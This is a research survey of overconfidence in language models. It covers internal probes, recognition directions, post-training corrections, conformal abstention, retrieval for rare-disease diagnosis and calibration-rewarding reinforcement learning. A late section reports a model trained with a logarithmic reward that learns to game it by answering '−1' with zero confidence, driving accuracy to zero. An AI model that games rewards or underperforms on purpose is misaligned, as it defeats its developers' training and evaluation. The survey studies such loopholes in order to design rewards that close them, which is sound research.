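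The evidence that reward contributes to overconfidence is stronger because researchers have varied it directly. With the same starting model, changing the reward model, the KL penalty or the ceiling on preference training changed calibration or the number of confident errors. But a single pass of DPO had small effects, and reward cannot explain the overconfidence that had already appeared after instruction tuning. In Tülu 3, about a quarter of the added confident errors came from instruction tuning and the rest from the two stages that followed. It is unknown whether the split is similar in commercial models, because their developers rarely release intermediate versions.

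## Evidence from inside the network

An overconfident model might have no internal sign that its answer could be wrong, or it might have one that does not show in its answer. Developers can train the model to report such a sign or read it from the network themselves, but if there is none, the missing information has to come from outside, for example from a search. Benchmarks cannot separate the two cases because they record only what the model writes. With open models, researchers can also record the activations, the numbers the network computes for every token at each layer, and change them to see how this affects the answer.

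### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher asks the model a few thousand questions, saves the activations from one layer at one token, and marks each answer right or wrong. The probe learns to predict the marks from the activations, and the researcher tests it on new questions. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations.

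An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The predictions generalized only partly to new tasks and were less well calibrated there.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also tests a model before it has written anything. A linear probe on the activations at the last token of a programming problem predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. But prompt length alone gave 0.66, so the probe may partly rely on recognising long problems. The study therefore also trained probes on activations after removing the part that can be linearly predicted from length.

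Obscurity is another such clue besides length. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, so a probe that detects obscurity will predict errors without detecting what the particular model knows. *No Answer Needed* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that saw the text of the question but none of the model's activations. On TriviaQA, one of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe. A classifier can therefore predict errors within a single set of questions without access to the network.

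A probe may find information about the model's own knowledge that the network does not use. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read correctness from the activations at some tokens, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence. A linear probe's failure does not prove the information is absent, because such a probe captures only linearly accessible information (*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, 2026).

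### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe can warn of errors on out-of-distribution questions only if it works on material unlike its training set. The probes in *No Answer Needed*, trained on TriviaQA, predicted errors on other datasets significantly better than the outside classifiers did, which suggests that they detected something about the model as well as the questions. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, on which no method predicted success well.

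*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares how changes in language style, medical specialty and question collection affect its probes. The probes mostly kept working when the style changed. Changing the question collection harmed their performance more than changing the style or specialty, even when both collections came from exams. This is a problem in practice because most people would expect a probe fitted on one medical exam to work on another.

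Other probes classify supplied statements as true or false, rather than predicting whether the model's own answer will be right. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found AUROCs above 0.95 within each domain. Some worked well on other domains, but a probe trained on one special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, meaning it ranked them mostly the wrong way round. Training on all the domains together gave good results on all of them. This model therefore has a general signal, but a researcher who trains on one domain may miss it. Post-training seems to have rearranged the signal. Probes carried over between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic ones, in which the model agrees with a user's mistake, much better in base models than in chat models.

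*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests the effect of unfamiliarity most directly. It measures how well probes separate true from false statements as the statements become less like pretraining text. Based on four model families and four datasets, it concludes that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to that text. If so, the internal signal of truth is weakest on unfamiliar material, where users most need a warning.

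### Familiar names and the default to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a narrower signal that shows whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Many directions in the set have a recognisable meaning.

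In all four categories, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activates the main known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-name direction.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by strengthening them in the chat version and asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and in a separate example it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers prevented the network from writing to this direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2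 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, about twice the usual size of the activations, so they show what the directions can do better than how much they affect answers in ordinary use.

The researchers found the directions in the base model, so post-training appears to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusals. The signal also affects recall. Later parts of the network normally collect facts from the name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made those parts draw less on the name.

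Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks and discover it secretly plans* describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default but is inhibited when the model recognizes the subject of the question. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the model about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When they switched on the "known answer" signal, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess.

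This mechanism can go wrong because it responds to the name, while the question is about a particular fact. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, for example, a player counted as known once the model got two facts about him right, even if it did not know his birthplace. Anthropic reports that the default can also fail without any intervention, when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Confident errors should then be most common for half-familiar names. The peak that Huang and colleagues found among PopQA subjects of low to middling popularity is consistent with this, but they did not measure the recognition signal on those questions.

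Two further results from Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can contain signs of doubt that its answers don't show. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its activations distinguished them from known ones. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, the researchers found a separate direction that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Among questions the model attempted, this direction predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which makes it a useful signal but far from a reliable one.

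### Confident errors layer by layer

Huang and colleagues examined how confident errors form inside Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and calculates which token would rank first. They compared right and wrong answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95. The table shows the average depth, as a percentage of the network's layers, at which the answer's first token moved into first place and stayed there.

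| Model | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 98.2% | 98.2% |

In Mistral-7B, the leading token was barely ahead of the runner-up for the first 26 of 32 layers. Within three more layers, it became about 55 times as probable as the runner-up (a lead of more than 4 points on a logarithmic scale). The pattern was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that a confident error gives "no early warning signal".

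Linear probes trained on activations from three versions of Mistral-7B separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31.

The two results differ partly because the methods measure different things. The logit lens shows how far the top token leads the others, whether or not it is right. The researchers chose both groups from cases where the model ended up nearly certain, so the groups unsurprisingly look alike on this measure. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that have no effect on the next token.

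Selecting only confident answers also removes those on which an internal warning lowered the model's confidence. Suppose a warning is active for 80% of 1,000 wrong answers and 10% of 1,000 right ones. When active, it lowers confidence below 0.95 nine times out of ten, and without it confidence always stays above that level. The confident errors then consist of 80 answers with the warning and 200 without it, so 29% have the warning, compared with 1% of the confident right answers. The selection has reduced the difference from 70 percentage points to 27. The layer-by-layer results therefore describe the errors that remained confident despite any warning, and they cannot show that the model lacks one.

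The probe results have problems too. Huang and colleagues report using 2,000 confident errors, but by their own counts only one of the three versions made that many. They may have used the same questions for all three, in which case some of those questions were not confident errors for the other two. The mix of questions could also have helped the probes. In the assistant version of Mistral-7B, PopQA supplied 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident right answers. If the probes' examples had the same mix, a probe that only recognised which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.61. The reported figures are well above that, so the probes probably did detect some signal of correctness, but it may be weaker than the figures suggest.

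The claim that overconfidence arises only in the last layers is also doubtful. At layer 16, post-trained Mistral-7B already spread its probability over far fewer tokens than the base model did. The lens may be misleading at that depth, because training prepares only the last layer's activations for conversion into tokens. An answer could form in earlier layers without being detectable with the lens.

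A network can contain a sign that its answer is wrong without containing the right answer. For each confident error, Huang and colleagues ranked the first token of the true answer among all the tokens the model could have produced. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B, so the right answer was often near the top. On PopQA, which has more rare facts, the median ranks were 42 and 16, so for many of those facts the best a model could do with an internal warning is abstain.

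### How a model produces a stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence in an answer only when someone asks for it, or it might evaluate the answer while writing it and retrieve that evaluation when asked. Kumaran and colleagues tested both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, developed by their employer, Google DeepMind. Their prompt contained a question, the model's short answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

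Changing those activations nevertheless moved the stated confidence up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same kind of change at the final token before the rating had its largest effect at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect. The researchers also copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence even though the question and answer stayed the same.

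They then blocked the final token from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. The difference supports the idea that the model stores an evaluation just after the answer and retrieves it later. However, blocking the line break had this effect only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information may have reached the final token through the text in between.

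The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, though Magistral's reasoning text contained some of the same information.

The stored evaluation contains more information than token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was worse than the answer's average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

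These experiments do not show whether overconfidence is already present in the stored evaluation or arises when the model turns that evaluation into a number or phrase. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, at least in smaller models. It reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their internal activations contain information about correctness. Kumaran and colleagues used general trivia, mathematics and academic questions, so it remains unknown whether the stored evaluation is less accurate for rare facts.

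## Trials of corrections applied after training

Developers can correct a trained model's confidence without changing the network. Some corrections need only a different prompt, such as presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. Recalibration adjusts the confidence values the model produces, so it can use only the information in those values. Other methods add information by drawing more samples, consulting a second model or searching a database. An abstention rule can then withhold answers when the resulting confidence is too low.

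### Rescaling the confidence values

Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. For a question with two options, a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94 (ln 19). Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.47, which is a probability of about 0.81. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.9 into 0.75, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

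Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so with two options it cannot lower the model's confidence in its answer below 0.5, even if the model is right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling removes this restriction by multiplying the log-odds by one number and adding another. Adding −2.2, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.5. Isotonic regression sorts the answers by confidence and fits a step function that never decreases, averaging the outcomes of neighbouring answers wherever accuracy would otherwise fall. Because it assumes no fixed formula, it can fit more complicated errors than Platt scaling, but it needs more data.

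All three methods replace every confidence of 0.9 with the same new value. The earlier example model gives 0.9 to every answer but gets 95% of common questions and 45% of rare ones right. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for both groups to 0.75, which is 20 points too low for the common questions and still 30 points too high for the rare ones. No single value can fit both groups, because their accuracies are 50 points apart. A temperature fitted on the full mixture would change nothing, because the model's overall accuracy is already 90%. To treat the groups differently, a correction needs more information, such as the popularity counts that Ni and colleagues used.

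### Samples grouped by meaning

Sampling agreement provides further information because it shows whether the model would give the same answer again. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, also takes the other answers into account. A second, smaller language model compares the samples in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of samples in a group, the semantic entropy is

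−Σ p ln p

summed over the groups. Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If seven samples agree and the other three share a different answer, the entropy is 0.61. If the other three all differ, it is 0.94, although sampling agreement is 0.7 in both cases. Entropy is not a probability, so it can rank answers but needs a further correction before anyone can read it as confidence.

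Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested agreement with 100 further samples as a measure of confidence. They tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on science and trivia questions. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probability and 0.635 for stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on the science and trivia questions.

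Repeated sampling fails to detect an error when the model keeps making it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong birth year for an obscure engineer. Ten samples will all name that year about 82% of the time, giving an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, the same scores as a consistently correct answer. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.98. Most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled were of this kind.

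### A second opinion from another model

Another model may not share the error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine two kinds of disagreement:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own samples

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's samples and the other models' samples

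If the model always answers "1743", its own disagreement is 0. Total uncertainty is then 1 if four other models each give a different year, and 0.5 if two of the four also answer "1743".

The trial used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep compute equal, it compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. On average, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than disagreement among one model's own samples on all ten tasks, with the largest gain (0.15) on HotpotQA. The method also helped with confident errors, because among the 5% of answers with the most consistent samples, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

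The gain is smaller when measured by the accuracy of the answers a user would see. On HotpotQA, after the system withheld the least certain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with own disagreement. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, total uncertainty did worse, with 73.0% against 75.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the method is weak there because many of the questions have several valid answers. Shared misconceptions would also weaken it, since models that repeat the same popular error do not disagree. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still close to chance.

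In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run a second model once over the first model's answer, without having it generate its own, and record the probability it assigns to each token. In their example, Llama 3 8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a score based on the second model's probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities.

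The results were less consistent on trivia. On TriviaQA questions, the same Qwen model's surprise at Llama 3 8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own token probabilities. Gorbett and Jana also report that semantic entropy and other methods that generate more text can have a higher AUROC, but require 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

Checking one model's answers against another's works less well when both make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, random guessing would have led them to the same wrong option a third of the time. Actual models agreed substantially more often, and two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated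 errors, so a second model's answer may become less useful as a check as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where models can easily agree on a wrong answer because there are so few to choose from. Models that have to supply a birth year themselves can give many more different answers.

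### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention chooses a confidence threshold that comes with a guaranteed limit on wrong answers. One version limits them as a share of all questions. With a limit of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, say 99, and record the model's confidence in each answer and whether it is right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers with confidence above it. These are the errors the system would have made.
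3. Choose the lowest threshold at which this count plus one is at most 10% of the number of calibration questions plus one. With 99 questions, that allows nine errors.
4. Answer a new question only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

The extra one stands for the new question, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The guarantee can be proved by scoring each wrong answer at its confidence and each right answer at zero. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked. The system answers it wrongly only if its score is among the ten highest, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10%.

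The guarantee holds for any model, even if its confidence values are not calibrated. But if those values barely vary with accuracy, as in Ravikumar's recommendations, the system may have to abstain on nearly everything to stay within the limit.

The promised 10% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong therefore meets the limit, although half of its answers are wrong. The limit is also an average over all subjects, so the permitted errors can all fall on rare ones.

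The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect how probable the data are. Distribution shift violates this assumption. With an error limit of 11% and enough calibration questions, the example model with 0.9 confidence would answer every question, because only about 10% of its answers are wrong. But a user who asked only about rare subjects would get a wrong answer 55% of the time.

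### Retrieval and abstention on rare diseases

Retrieval, unlike further sampling, can supply facts a model never learned. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, compared language models with a retrieval system on the diagnosis of rare diseases. They sampled 2,000 published patient records, each with a confirmed diagnosis and a list of findings such as seizures or short stature. Of these patients, 939 had a disease that affects fewer than one person in 100,000. The models' output listed up to five possible diseases for each patient, with a stated confidence for each disease.

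Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right disease first for 40.6% of patients with the less rare diseases and 4.3% of those with the rarest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.42 for the first group and 0.73 for the second. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply a mean confidence of roughly 0.8 in both groups, so its confidence hardly fell while its accuracy fell by a factor of nine. This estimate is approximate because the researchers matched disease names by a slightly different rule when they calculated the ECE.

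The model's stated confidence still ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.905 on the rarest diseases, but its average token probability scored only 0.36, worse than chance. Good ranking could not make the system reliable because too few of its answers were right. If a model is right on a share p of cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on those it answers cannot exceed p/c. Out of 1,000 patients, Qwen2.5-VL-32B would diagnose 43 correctly, so if it answered for only 100 of them, at most 43 of those answers could be right. No recalibration or conformal threshold can raise this limit, because such methods select among the same answers.

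The retrieval system compares a patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Jiang and colleagues measured its confidence as the difference between its two highest scores. Among the 10% of the rarest cases where this difference was largest, its first diagnosis was right 74% to 83% of the time, compared with 2% to 18% for the small language models using their own confidence. The retrieval system's result is a range because each model returned usable output for a slightly different set of patients.

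That comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, since many of them gave the same confidence to so many cases that they could not single out 10% to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, answered 92% of cases. The table shows accuracy when every system answers 10% of the rarest cases, with ties broken in the language model's favour. The figures for the models' own confidence come from subtracting the published differences.

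| Model | Right on all the rarest cases | Ceiling when answering 10% | Own confidence | Retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 46% | 13% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 42% | 28% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3% | 43% | 25% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.8% | 100% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% | 79% | 76% |

The retrieval system had no clear advantage over the much larger DeepSeek models. Selecting a tenth of cases by the DeepSeek models' stated confidence was about as accurate, even though these models were wrong on most of the rarest diseases.

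Retrieval in this study replaced the language models' answers with its own rather than correcting their confidence. Its answers were right for 25.6% of the rarest cases. That accuracy may be inflated, because curators wrote many of the disease profiles partly from the same case reports as the patient records. The researchers had already removed findings that appeared in a profile only because of the patient's own report. When they removed every finding that the report supported, accuracy on the selected tenth fell to 12.3%. This stricter test probably goes too far, because it also removes genuine medical knowledge. In three independent collections with 243 patients, the system's first diagnosis was right 23% of the time, close to the main result, though the rate ranged from 0% to 54% across collections.

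The confidence measure mattered as much as the system. Accuracy on the selected tenth was 81% when Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the difference between the retrieval system's top two scores, but 46% when they used the highest score alone. The highest score partly reflects how many findings a doctor recorded, because more findings raise the scores of all diseases together. Taking the difference removes this shared part.

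But the shared part can help determine whether the right answer is on the list. In a separate test on finding scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, the difference was better than the highest score at showing whether the first abstract was relevant, but worse at showing whether any relevant abstract was available.

The study also tested conformal thresholds. Guaranteeing 80% accuracy while answering a tenth of cases would require a calibration set of about 26,600 patients, largely because the system's measured accuracy was only about one percentage point above the target. When the test patients had diseases that were missing from the calibration data, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of trials, compared with 13% to 23% when the researchers split the patients at random. Patients with the same disease tend to be diagnosed correctly or incorrectly together, so the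 calibration set contained less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would. The 11% to 44% range is more relevant to clinics, which will regularly see diseases missing from their calibration sets.

### Corrections used on a new task

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task helps on another. Their eight main models graded answers in eight areas, including arithmetic, code and summaries. They fitted corrections to each model in one area and applied them in each of the others, which gave 448 transfers. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of the transfers, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area made the score worse in 9%.

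Temperature scaling looks safe here partly because the uncorrected confidence was so bad. It lowered the average Brier score from 0.41 to 0.27, but a constant guess of 0.5 would score 0.25, so moving extreme values towards 0.5 was bound to help. Platt scaling can carry over the average accuracy of the task it was fitted on, which may be wrong for the new task.

Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another was riskier for better-calibrated models. It worsened the score in 55% of transfers for four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score from 0.23 to 0.28, while fitting on 16 labels from the new task improved it to 0.18. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

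A correction made without labels from the new task can work only if it relies on some assumption about that task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks that contain the same questions. The model has the same confidence on both, but it is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Without labels, a correction has to give the same corrected confidence for both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

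The binary-agreement method of Zollo and colleagues assumes that agreement between sampled answers tracks accuracy. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the researchers record only whether the answers match. One match reveals little about a question, but the share of matches among many questions with similar confidence gives an estimate of their average agreement. If answers with a token probability near 0.9 match 70% of the time, isotonic regression replaces 0.9 with about 0.7. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. When the calibration and test questions came from the same set, the method reduced the ECE of token probability from 0.197 to 0.069 without any labels.

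In a second version, the researchers first trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict whether two answers would match. The table shows the ECE of both versions when the calibration and test questions came from different languages or question sets.

| Confidence measure | New languages | New mathematics set | New science or trivia set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
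| Token probability, corrected | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Classifier on activations, corrected | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Correcting token probability helped with new languages but was worse than no correction on a new mathematics set. The version with the classifier did better in all three cases. These shifts were fairly mild, from one mathematics set to another or between sets of science and trivia questions, and the method's theoretical guarantee does not hold when there is any shift. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the match between confidence and agreement among sampled answers, so the method can still assign high confidence to any wrong answer that a model repeats consistently.

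Calibration suffers more when test questions differ more from the training questions. In *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems had an expected calibration error of 0.730 on factual questions. Further training on unlabelled factual questions, which taught the model to match its confidence to how often its sampled answers agreed, reduced the error to 0.290. Zhang and colleagues warn that such training can make a model settle on one wrong answer with confidence near 1, and they use agreement rates from earlier in training to reduce this risk.

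A correction can also use labelled examples in the prompt. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a model's next answer would be right, based on the model's confidence and accuracy on the labelled examples before the question. They trained it on three models and ten tasks, then applied it to four other models and eight other tasks. It reduced the average ECE by 41% to 73%, depending on the model and how they chose the examples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples, the ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.045. The method covers only classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of labels, and it needs labelled examples from each new task.

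### Cost, access and behaviour under shift

Recalibration adds almost no computation to an answer, while sampling multiplies the computation needed. This matters most for reasoning models, because every sample contains a long chain of reasoning. Zollo and colleagues needed 800 responses to fit the version of their method that uses a classifier. Measuring agreement across 100 samples per question would take 800 responses for only eight questions.

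| Method | Cost of a new question | What it needs | Behaviour under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt or isotonic scaling | One answer | Confidence values and labelled questions | Can be worse than no correction, but a few new labels help |
| Binary agreement | One answer | Unlabelled questions, each answered at least twice | Mixed with token probability, better with a classifier |
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | Often ten or more answers | Text of the answers and a rule for matching them | Needs no fitted correction to rank answers, but misses repeated errors |
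| Disagreement between models | One extra reading or several extra answers | A second model, and its token probabilities if it only reads | Needs no fitted correction to rank answers, but misses shared errors |
| Conformal abstention | Same as the confidence measure it uses | Labelled questions like those users will ask | Guarantee no longer holds |
| Retrieval | A search | A source that covers the subject | Depends on whether the source covers the new questions |

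Some of these methods can still work on commercial models whose activations are not available. Zollo and colleagues also trained their classifier on the activations of a different, open model that was given the question and answer. This version had an average ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.084 and 0.708 for the equivalent classifier trained on the activations of the model that answered the question.

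## Trials of training that rewards calibration

A developer can change the reward during reinforcement learning so that the model gets a higher reward when its stated confidence is accurate, whereas recalibration leaves the network unchanged. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1.

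### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

The RLCR reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the reward, so reporting the true probability earns the most. The model then earns p² on average, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.16. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated but earns nothing, so the reward does not encourage such answers.

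A logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to the correctness reward can fail. A model that states confidence q then gets 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows the expected reward when the model reports its confidence honestly.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
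| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores higher if it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence. A larger bonus for right answers cannot fully close this loophole, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also reply "−1" with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic reward, it learned to reply "−1" almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR, it made real guesses and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic reward did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

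### Results for RLCR

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B either with RLCR or with a reward for correctness alone. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often did not contain the answer. The other training set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

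| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and greatly reduced expected calibration error. On other question sets, it roughly halved the calibration error but left it high. When the researchers sampled the model repeatedly, it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

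RLCR also made calibration worse on one set, which is not visible in the averages over other sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got 91% right but had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. With 91% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.09 to the ECE, so most of the 0.30 must be underconfidence. RLCR seems to have lowered confidence fairly broadly, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. It also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC on the same set rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

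The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of possible errors did. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09 and its average response fell from 249 tokens to 113. The comparison is imperfect because the correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence.

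The method also lowered ECE on HotpotQA in two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo 2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

### Rewards that a model can game

Tan and colleagues worked out in July 2026 which rewards are safe from the loophole in the logarithmic score. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. Training cannot favour worse answers or dishonest confidence if the reward meets three conditions:

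1. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
2. At every confidence c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
3. At confidence near zero, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

Under the second condition, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. At a confidence of 0.75, for example, the reward for a wrong answer has to fall three times as fast as the reward for a right answer rises, which matches the penalty of 3 points for a confidence target of 0.75. The third condition protects accuracy, because when the model reports honestly, a small increase in its chance of being right changes its expected reward at the rate f − g. If a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one near zero confidence, the first condition ensures that it also does at every higher confidence.

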